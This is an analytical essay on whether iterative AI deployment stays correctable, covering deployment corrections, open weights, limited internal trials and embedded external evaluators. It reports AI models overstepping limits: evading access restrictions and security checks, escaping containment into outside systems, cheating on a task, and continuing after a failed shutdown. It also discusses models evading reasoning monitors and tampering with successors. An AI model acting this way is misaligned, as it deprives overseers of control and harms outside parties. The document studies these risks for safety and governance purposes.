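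People may also lose the skills that AI replaces. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models mathematically how this could trap them. In the model, people who delegate work to an AI at first get equal or better results with less effort. As more people delegate, fewer check the output, unnoticed errors spread, and people become worse at judging the work. Past some threshold, everyone's results deteriorate, but delegating still saves each person effort, so nobody has a reason to be the only one to stop.

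That is a theory, without any measurement of where the threshold lies. There is still no good evidence that lost skills have kept an organisation from cutting back on AI. If this did happen, it would probably be the slowest kind of entrenchment to reverse, because a company can restore an old model overnight but people may need years to relearn a profession. It would also worsen the information problem as well as the power problem, because errors would be harder to notice.

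### What a developer can take back

AI served from a company's own computers is unusually easy to change. OpenAI undid its sycophantic update of April 2025 in about a day, whereas a country that regrets a nuclear power station or a motorway network faces decades of expensive work. By Collingridge's measures, a hosted model has a very low control cost, at least for the engineers.

Developers also have choices short of withdrawal. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort them into five kinds:

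- banning particular users, or allowing only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use the model, or how many can use it
- removing or filtering abilities, such as writing malicious code
- forbidding certain uses, or cutting the model off from outside tools
- shutting the model down

A developer can combine these, for example by blocking everyone except emergency services while it investigates a fault. Most corrections therefore don't have to cut off everyone who depends on a model, which is an advantage over older technologies.

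A developer that is able to restrict or withdraw a model may still be reluctant to do it. A sudden restriction can break customers' products and damage the developer's reputation, and customers may leave for a less careful rival. Contracts may also guarantee a minimum uptime, which puts pressure on the developer to restore a dangerous model early. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. Hardly anyone had built anything on either of them. Companies may be less willing to act once many products rely on a model.

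A released model can also become dangerous months after it passed its tests, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it, for instance by connecting it to new tools. By then it may be part of many other products. Collingridge's dilemma can therefore arise within the life of a single model, since the need to withdraw it may become clear only when withdrawal is hardest.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers prepare for this before release by deciding what would trigger a restriction and who may order it, writing contracts that permit emergency shutdowns, and having customers keep a backup for critical work. They also suggest that companies could pool the losses from a withdrawal, as shipowners do with some of their liabilities. This is very close to what Collingridge meant by paying for flexibility.

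OpenAI's long notice periods are for planned retirements, and the GPT-4o case provides little evidence about emergencies. Both of OpenAI's quick reversals, in April and August 2025, relied on having another model that people could safely use. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer discovers that its model has been secretly seizing computing power. The developer cannot restore any earlier model until it has checked them for the same behaviour, so every customer loses the service at once. A fault shared by a whole series of models would test the fourth premise much more severely than anything OpenAI has had to undo.

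A model that its developer can easily change may still be hard for society to control. Lai notes that OpenAI alone decided which models existed and which was the default, and that users had no formal say. They got GPT-4o back by complaining publicly. Such central control is very useful when a developer wants to correct a mistake, but if the developer doesn't think it has made one, everyone else has to rely on protests, lawsuits or new laws.

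### When schools and courts say no

People can also cut back their use of AI without the developer's help. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Education Week, 2026) reports that the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. ChatGPT had been available for nearly four years by then, and the habits formed in that time had not made restrictions politically impossible.

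It is too early to tell how well the restrictions work. A district can control its own lessons and computers much more easily than a pupil's phone at home, so the bans may reduce students' reliance on AI in class but not elsewhere. The districts also restricted only students' use. A school that had replaced staff or rebuilt its administration around AI would find it harder to go back. Still, the districts acted against a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and they can lift or tighten their rules as evidence comes in, so the restrictions are themselves fairly corrigible.

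Courts have stopped automated systems before. Eguiluz and colleagues describe SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court ruled in 2020 had violated human rights. They warn that such systems are hard to change once institutions have built them into their work. The ruling shows that courts can still overturn them, at least where the law gives somebody grounds to sue and a single government runs the system. A general-purpose chatbot has millions of separate uses, so courts have no comparable target.

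### Weights that nobody can recall

All these remedies are much weaker once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their scheme because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

OpenAI gave this as a reason for keeping GPT-3 on its own servers in 2020. It wrote that hosting felt safer than an open release, where "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". In its 2024 submission it added that people with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards and can train it further to strengthen harmful abilities. A developer should therefore test an open model in the altered forms malicious users could plausibly make.

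OpenAI does not oppose all open releases. Since GPT-2 it has released the weights of other models, including the speech transcription model Whisper. It told the government that open weights help researchers study models and let people run them on their own devices. If a future open model posed a severe risk, OpenAI argued, reducing that risk might depend on making society more resilient, for example by giving the operators of critical infrastructure early access to AI for cyber defence or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI sells access to hosted models, so this position suits its business, but the point about recall holds regardless.

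People also copy and modify models whose weights have been released. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family. Many of them probably have few users, but if someone found a serious fault in the original, Alibaba could not repair them all or even list the copies that people had altered privately.

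Cloud companies might recover a little control. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale use of AI runs on big computing clusters, whose owners could help identify a harmful deployment and shut it down. This could stop a fraud operation that rents thousands of chips, but not someone running a small model on their own computer.

Open release does reduce another kind of entrenchment, because a customer who holds the weights depends much less on the company that made them. Some of GPT-4o's defenders asked OpenAI to publish its weights so that they could keep it for good. Others tried to preserve it without permission by using the API to train imitations of it, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, so even a hosted model may partly survive its withdrawal. Publishing GPT-4o's weights would have let its admirers keep using it whatever OpenAI decided, but it would also have prevented OpenAI from taking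 the model away from the people it was harming.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot go back to hosting the only copy. Hosting the model for a year first lets the developer see how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish. However, hosted use reveals little about what people will do with the model once they can remove its safeguards.

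## Limited and internal deployment as a first step

Developers learn about a model by releasing it publicly, but a public release also makes people depend on the model. In 2026 OpenAI increasingly emphasized limited deployment, which is meant to let it learn much of what it needs to know before people depend on the model. The first users are usually the company's own staff, and OpenAI fixes problems before it widens access.

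Suppose a developer gives a new model to 200 employees and discovers a serious fault after three weeks. It can switch the model off the same afternoon, because no customer has built a product on it and the employees can go back to the old one. Limited deployment also relies less on two other premises in OpenAI's argument. Lessons don't have to carry over to a different model, because the developer can retrain the same one and try it again. They also can't arrive too late, provided the developer waits for them before giving more people access.

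### The long-running model

OpenAI's main example is a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that this model had disproved the well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what happened during limited internal use of the model.

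The model did things that none of the existing tests had captured. In one case it was told to report a result only on the company's internal messaging system. It spent about an hour getting past a restriction on outside access, then also published the result on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such a restriction. In another case the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security check blocked it, it evaded the check and told the user it was doing so.

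OpenAI traced much of the trouble to controls that checked one action at a time. In a session lasting hours or days, every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would not have approved. Tests designed for short tasks do little to reveal this problem.

The company suspended access to the model and then worked through the following steps:

1. It turned the failures into new tests.
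2. It trained the model further, for example to remember its instructions in long sessions, where its models had tended to lose track of them.
3. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at what the model is doing.
4. It gave users a clearer view of the model's actions.
5. It replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, with the new safeguards in place.
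6. It restored limited access and continued to monitor the model.

In the replays, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the low rating may be partly due to luck. By the time of the July report, staff had been using the model again for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no further serious evasion of its safeguards.

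### Two ways to read the case

OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers need to watch real use and be able to stop it. This is a convincing argument for a small trial over an immediate public launch. A few employees encountered the fault instead of several hundred million customers, and OpenAI could withdraw the model without causing a protest or breaking a contract.

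But the same events can also be read as a warning. By OpenAI's account, the public posting happened during an internal evaluation, not during everyday work. A longer test in a properly sealed environment might well have revealed the same persistence, so this failure supports better testing as much as it supports deployment. OpenAI also only learned that its restrictions were inadequate because the model got past them.

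OpenAI also could not take back what the model had published. The model had entered a public competition with an improved way of training a small language model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. This did no harm and may even have helped the field. Still, an internal trial had permanently changed something outside the company, and the information could have been dangerous.

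The trial limited how many people used the model much more than it limited what the model could access. The number of users is a fair measure of how much damage a chatbot that only answers questions might do, but permissions matter more for a model that works alone for days with software tools.

The case also provides little evidence that lessons from one model carry over to the next, because OpenAI applied most of them to the model they came from, though it hopes they will shape future releases. The replays used situations in which the model had already failed, so they are better evidence that OpenAI fixed known faults than that it would catch new ones.

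### Harm without any release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them while the company was testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

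Releasing the model more slowly could not have prevented this, because it had not been released. OpenAI's staff began treating it as a security incident on 5 July, about two weeks before the company published its encouraging account of the long-running model. That account recommended monitoring whole sessions, but OpenAI later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on staff use and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

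A Meta model still in development also broke into an outside company's system after an independent testing firm misconfigured the model's internet access, according to an article on US Rep. Lieu's website (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Testers who are supposed to find a model's dangers before its public release can therefore give it the opportunity to do damage.

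### The slowdown in August and the release of Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the definition of this level from the company's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

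OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model at the High level. At Critical, the next level up, it requires them during development too, whatever the company's plans for release (OpenAI). The rule therefore already covered the danger that a sufficiently capable model can pose before anyone outside the company uses it.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stronger security requirements. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the Hugging Face incident had made the new safeguards more urgent but had not directly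 prompted them.

OpenAI's monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used to run, and the company wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Collingridge had warned that flexibility usually requires sacrifices, and OpenAI was making some of them before it knew which mistakes the monitoring would catch. If its monitors flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff now had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were otherwise expected to pause the activity.

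On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model, and set out the safeguards for release. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September Astra was on the market and so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to save computing capacity.

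Five weeks had passed since OpenAI first warned that the model might be Critical, which was apparently enough time to build extra safeguards. The framework had also led the company to stop some of its work in response to a test result. But limited use postpones entrenchment only while access stays limited, and five weeks is too short to discover harms that take months to develop.

### The pause in September

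On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training sent questions about its task to an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been offline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

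OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it carried out an investigation and added two independent layers of blocking. It decided to start a new training run with alignment improvements rather than resume training the model involved.

It has also built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reports. With that system and a prompt decision, the run on 20 September would have ended in about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours, and almost all of those 19 minutes would have been spent noticing the problem. The system shortens Collingridge's response time, but only for behaviour that a monitor recognises as wrong.

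The same outlet notes that OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on a single mathematics problem. A research project with a handful of human users can therefore use AI on a larger scale and in more complicated ways than most customers ever will, and the model may not yet have had the safety training required for release.

Some other incidents that OpenAI disclosed that month also reached outside the company. One internal model publicly exposed a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. In June an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, but the authorities were told only in September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Even so, the people responsible for the website might have wanted to act during the roughly three months before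 they were told.

### Reviews before each step

During the September pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Previously, developers concentrated such checks just before release. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability adds its own complexity.

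In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages in a model's life. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for their ordinary work, outside the isolated systems | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
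| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI keeps models isolated during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet reliably prevent harm. When it then relaxes the isolation for its own staff, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and computing infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and monitors every use of its frontier models.

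Because a model undergoes further tests between internal use and public release, staff use a less thoroughly tested version than the public will, and they give it access to more sensitive systems. Internal deployment is a cautious first step if the main worry is what large numbers of outside users will do with the model, but it could be the riskier choice if the worry is what the model itself might do, since the model would be operating inside the company that is building its successor.

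### Pachocki's essay

The most direct challenge to OpenAI's doctrine in 2026 came from the company's chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results had led him to strongly expect that rapid progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. On the current path, he expected the systems of the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as recent ones and to do more and more of their own development.

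Pachocki described AI research as largely an experimental science. Researchers make predictions, but the results of a large training run sometimes surprise them, and more capable systems produce results that are harder to interpret. This account is less reassuring than OpenAI's 2025 statement, which described a steady series of improving systems, even though Pachocki too thought that progress came mainly from growing computing power.

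Pachocki identified generalisation as the central problem of alignment: a model learns values in the situations its training covers and must apply them in others. He described two main ways to teach those values and found weaknesses in both. Developers can reward a model for following written principles, which works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face incident, the models followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that they should have inferred from their training. Developers can instead build on good conduct that a model has learned from its initial training text, but enough later training on very hard goals may teach it to reason its way around those values.

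Because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how values generalise, Pachocki considered the ability to check a model's alignment arguably even more important than the methods for producing it. OpenAI's main check has been to read its models' written reasoning, which it avoids rewarding or punishing so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything. But its evaluations indicated that this check was becoming less reliable, for three reasons:

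- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise.
- They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki hoped that researchers could overcome these difficulties, partly by building monitors that examine a model's internal activity. He reported that Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he was concerned that alignment research might not keep far enough ahead of the growth in models' abilities.

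He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wrote that OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary, but that this would not be enough. He argued that companies' voluntary commitments should become widely mandated safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He also argued that governments should make international coordination a top priority.

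The essay keeps OpenAI's premise that developers learn things from experience that they could not have worked out beforehand. Pachocki noted that training on human feedback and monitoring models' written reasoning both grew out of advances in AI itself. However, almost all the experience he described came from training and testing, so it supports building models to understand them much more than it supports selling them.

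It weakens two other premises. If a model can fail to apply its values in unfamiliar situations, and the main tool for noticing this is deteriorating, developers have less reason to assume that one model's good behaviour will carry over to the next. If labs cannot responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, safety lessons may arrive too late.

Pachocki mainly addressed whether society can survive the mistakes, and said little about whether people can still change course after a release. He called for "extreme caution" and worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He did not claim that catastrophe was likely, but he gave OpenAI no reason to assume that future errors would be small.

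An executive has little obvious reason to exaggerate his own company's failure to solve alignment, so the admission is more credible. But his proposal is not purely a sacrifice, because shared rules would also restrain OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI took up the idea later in September, when it promised to advocate international approaches for deciding when development should slow or stop.

A later OpenAI proposal goes further, according to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities until developers show that their safeguards are adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check, so two companies could accept the rule and still disagree about whether either had to stop.

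### Restricted release outside the company

A developer can also start with a small group of outsiders. In August Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners first. OpenAI now runs two such programmes, one for cybersecurity defenders and one for the life sciences, which give vetted users abilities that it withholds from everyone else.

Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos models is the closest comparison. Selected partners can use a powerful model for work such as security research. This limits misuse better than a public launch does, because criminals can't simply buy access and the developer can identify a partner who misuses the model.

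Limited deployment does less to address a model's own conduct. The UK AI Security Institute is about as careful and expert a user as a developer could choose, yet Mythos 5 still affected real people and organisations during the institute's hacking exercise. Anthropic might still have had trouble if it had kept the model internal, since OpenAI's July incident involved no outside users. For this kind of risk, how well the model was isolated mattered more than how careful or expert its users were.

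Restricted release also does not settle what should justify wider access. A trial may produce no incidents because the model is safe, or because its few users never tried what the public will try.

### What a small trial cannot reveal

Limited deployment is good for finding faults in a model's behavior but much worse for finding the model's effects on people. One long session can contain thousands of actions, so a few employees may generate enough evidence to find a recurring fault.

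A small trial may not reveal rare harms. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 people would average less than one case a week. Even if those people resembled the public, there would be about an even chance of seeing no case in a given week, and a single case would do little to show that the chatbot had contributed to it.

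AI company employees don't resemble the public, either. They have jobs, understand roughly how the model works and know that their employer is watching. They are unlikely to use the model to cheat at school or run a romance scam, and anyone inclined to depend on it emotionally may be reluctant to do so on a work account. Harms to institutions are even harder to detect internally. No internal trial can show how a court system would cope if every litigant could produce a hundred pages of plausible argument.

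A developer that relies on limited deployment still faces the information problem for effects on society. It can lengthen the trial and recruit a wider range of users, but each change brings the trial closer to an ordinary release and the entrenchment it was meant to avoid.

Entrenchment can also happen inside the company. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on AI agents, and the August slowdown delayed their work. The first people to depend on a new model may therefore be the people who decide whether to withdraw it. They can stop using it faster than millions of customers could, but they also have an interest in continuing.

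Internal use also removes a benefit OpenAI claimed for iterative deployment, that society gets time to adapt. Schools and lawmakers can't prepare for a model they have never heard of. If a company uses a powerful model privately for six months before releasing it, only its staff will have had that time to learn about it.

### Letting outsiders in

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed a way to make some of this knowledge available to outsiders in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its public release. Tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

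Apollo Research argues that some of the most serious risks of losing control may arise while a company uses a model internally. A misaligned model might run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Tampering is a particular problem for iterative deployment, because the model developers were learning from would be corrupting the one they meant to improve. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, so outsiders cannot judge these risks by testing the model alone. Evaluation awareness makes such tests even less informative.

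It recommends placing outside evaluators inside the company, with the same access as an employee. They could then examine a model throughout training and internal use, and see how staff respond when something goes wrong.

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

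Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look at training, evaluations and internal deployment, and at whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because readers can at least tell when the assessors found no evidence because they couldn't look.

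Transluce has a narrower task. Its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward gaming. They will report to both the company and the public (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Critics think the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx objects to such limits because employees help outsiders discover what they have failed to ask about (MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;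 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting the company's statement on things they learn informally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this, but he did not think the arrangement met Altman's commitment.

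In early December, Apollo Research disclosed that OpenAI had narrowed its access, and Nightingale's researchers warned that the pilot might end without a definite answer on whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

Even assessors with full access could influence the decision to deploy a model but not make it. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a committee of the board, can approve or reject its recommendations. An assessor who disagrees with the decision can publish a report, perhaps after a delay and with passages missing. If OpenAI kept to the timetable it followed with Astra, the model could already be in wide use by then.

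## Whether the mistakes can be survived and corrected

Trial and error works only if people can still notice and correct a mistake after it happens. OpenAI's fifth premise is that the mistakes made during iterative deployment will be of this kind. So far, that has been true for society as a whole. ChatGPT's flattery and the break-in at Hugging Face did harm, but people were able to investigate afterwards and make changes. But if the families suing OpenAI over suicides are right about the cause, some individuals have suffered harm that a better model can't undo.

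We can infer little about worse mistakes from the record so far. Suppose that each new generation of models had a 10% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. Ten generations would still pass without one about 35% of the time, so even a clean run of that length would be weak evidence that the danger is small. The evidence is weaker still if the early models could do less damage than the later ones.

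### Precautions first, then trial and error

Other dangerous technologies have raised the same problem. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why hazardous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They concluded that regulators had often acted quite intelligently, though they had expected to find that regulators had done badly or been lucky. Both had worked for Lindblom, whose case for small steps also shaped Collingridge's remedy.

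Morone and Woodhouse argue that ordinary trial and error needs errors that people can bear and feedback that is fairly prompt and understandable. Environmental hazards often fail to meet one or both conditions. Polluted groundwater can take centuries to recover, and persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. Decision makers can't analyse everything in advance because they lack the information to do so. Morone and Woodhouse therefore recommend changing the situation so that errors become bearable and visible, and then proceeding by trial and error.

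Their best example is recombinant DNA research. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. Laboratories had to be built to contain the organisms, and researchers had to choose organisms that would be unlikely to establish themselves outside if they escaped. Researchers then simulated worst cases under controlled conditions, concentrating on the strain of bacteria that most experiments used. When a feared hazard did not appear, the institutes relaxed the rules a little and researchers tested the next one. Eventually the institutes dropped all the bans and most of the containment requirements. If the tests had gone badly, the same procedure would have led to stricter rules.

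Reactor designers could not test the worst case in this way. A deliberate meltdown might spread radiation widely, and it would show only one of the many ways a meltdown can unfold. The designers therefore assumed that people would make mistakes and tried to build reactors that could withstand them. At Three Mile Island in 1979, managers, operators and designers all made errors, but the average radiation dose within fifty miles was less than 1% of what residents receive each year from natural sources.

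A similar chain of errors at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people in 1984. The plant had safety equipment, and on paper its precautions would have looked much the same as those at the other site. But its managers had turned off the cooling unit, the device for burning off escaping gas was out of service, and the spare tank was full.

This history has limits as evidence. Morone and Woodhouse studied only the United States and left out military technology, and they allow that luck and delayed harm explain part of the record. Lowrance, in *And Grappling With Its Risks*, discussed their question alongside Bhopal, the Chernobyl accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Morone and Woodhouse were also too quick to think that the threat to the ozone layer had eased. Scientists had reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments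 agreed to cut production of the gases responsible.

### What this approach would demand of AI developers

Morone and Woodhouse describe several points at which someone can step in before an error becomes a catastrophe. Each has a plausible equivalent for AI.

| Where to step in | Example from older technologies | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the activity | The six banned classes of DNA experiment | No training run that could produce critical hacking ability until safeguards are ready |
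| Limit its scale | A proposed cap on production of ozone-depleting chemicals | Fewer copies of a model, shorter sessions and fewer permissions |
| Stop an error from becoming an accident | Emergency cooling for reactor cores | A monitor that pauses a model when it oversteps its instructions |
| Contain the accident | Reactor containment buildings | Computers with no connection to the internet |
| Reduce the damage | Building reactors far from towns | Stronger defences for hospitals, power grids and other likely targets |

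OpenAI now uses several of these measures. But it extended its monitoring after its models broke into another company's systems, and added layers of blocking after a research model reached the internet. Under the approach used for DNA research, a developer would put such protections in place before the first trial and remove them as tests found no problems. The developer would also have to show that each step was safe enough before taking it.

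The developer would first need a list of what could go wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. It also finds that new safety practices for the most advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

Cautious rules can also be too crude. The Delaney Clause in US food law forbids any additive that causes cancer in animals, however small the amount. As chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, they could find something objectionable in nearly all food, and regulators rarely applied the rule. A law that required developers to prove an AI model harmless in every use would probably be applied just as rarely.

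AI fits the DNA example only in part. Morone and Woodhouse attribute much of that success to scientists' ability to contain and test the hazard. A developer can test in a sealed laboratory whether its model can write an attack on a power grid. But testing what a very capable model would do with a real chance to escape human control is more like melting down a reactor as an experiment, because the test itself could cause the disaster. Unlike bacteria, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

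Learning from small errors takes preparation too. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the Davis-Besse reactor had revealed a similar problem, but the report seems to have got lost among the thousands that regulators received. After the accident, the industry set up an institute to collect and analyse such incidents. Companies still had a reason to keep quiet about possible improvements, because opponents could cite them as proof that existing reactors were unsafe, and regulators could then order expensive changes to every plant.

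AI developers have much the same incentive. They could reduce it by agreeing to report incidents promptly to a shared body that treats reports as routine rather than as admissions of fault. OpenAI seems to have known for months about its agents' misuse of a German wiki before other developers could learn from it. If such a body had existed, the other developers might have heard within days.

### What correctability costs

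All of this takes money and time, and Croy objected that nobody can tell how much to spend on correctability without predicting something about the mistakes. Croy also doubted the advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so the advice is useful only to someone who can tell which options will be worth having.

Croy is right that deciding whether to take a precaution requires a prediction, but a rough one is enough when the possible loss is very large. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and would reduce the damage from a certain mistake by $100 million. It is worth buying only if the mistake has at least a 20% chance of happening, and a developer would need a fairly good forecast to know that. If the precaution would prevent $100 billion of damage, a 0.02% chance is enough. Christiano's estimate of a 10% risk of AI takeover within a year could therefore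 be far too high and still justify a great deal of spending.

The same arithmetic can be abused, because it would justify almost any expense against any disaster that someone can imagine. It also holds only if the precaution works, and a developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

In 1982, American nuclear regulators proposed, among other requirements, that accidents at a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident, or to the risk of fatal cancer for people within fifty miles. Critics objected that the cancer limit would permit about three deaths per reactor each year, or 13,500 over thirty years for 150 reactors. Nobody could check whether a reactor met the goal, because the accidents were so rare that a hundred reactors would need hundreds of years to provide the evidence. Engineers instead had to add up the estimated chances of every sequence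 of faults they could think of, so the total left out any they had missed.

A developer that calls the risk from its models "low" has the same difficulty and a much shorter record. Morone and Woodhouse advise people facing it to start with the glaring risks and leave finer adjustments for later. According to figures they cite, highway safety programmes saved lives for about $140,000 each, while one device for controlling hydrogen in reactors cost $3 billion per life saved. In AI, disconnecting hacking tests from the internet by default looks like good value for money. The UK AI Security Institute made this change only after Mythos 5 had affected real organisations.

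Croy concluded that some of the alternatives under development should always be correctable. This is sensible for ordinary products, because customers disappointed by one company's model can switch to another. But keeping only some projects correctable gives no protection against a disaster that any one project could cause.

Croy's examples of urgent work that may justify less flexibility include the search for an AIDS cure and the rush to be first to market. The two cases seem quite different. Patients gain from a faster cure and would bear many of the risks of haste, whereas a company that is first to market keeps most of the profit while its mistakes may harm strangers.

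### Collingridge's conditions applied

Genus and Stirling recount that Collingridge studied failed technologies and identified conditions under which a society can survive its mistakes and learn from them. The table applies these conditions to models that stay on the developer's computers. Models with published weights would fail the third condition outright.

| Condition | Public release | Limited deployment |
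|---|---|---|
| Errors found quickly | Partly. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, but dependence on the chatbot took months to come to light. | Partly. An alarm caught a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, but small trials miss rare and slow harms. |
| Errors cheap | Not reliably. Most known faults did modest damage, but each one can reach hundreds of millions of people. | Only if the model's access is as limited as its users. A test with no customers still led to the Hugging Face break-in. |
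| Remedies cheap | Mostly. OpenAI restored an older version in about a day, though withdrawing a popular model for good took months. | Mostly. Staff can return to the older model at once, but a pause delays research and leaked information stays leaked. |
| Small units | No, unless the developer staggers the release. The same model otherwise goes to everyone. | Partly. Few people use the model, but one research project can run 10,000 agents. |
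| Short lead time | Yes. New models appear every few months. | Yes. The developer can change the model and try again without waiting for the next one. |
| Low capital needs | No. Training a leading model and serving the public both take enormous data centres. | No. The trial itself is cheap, but the developer has already paid for the training. |
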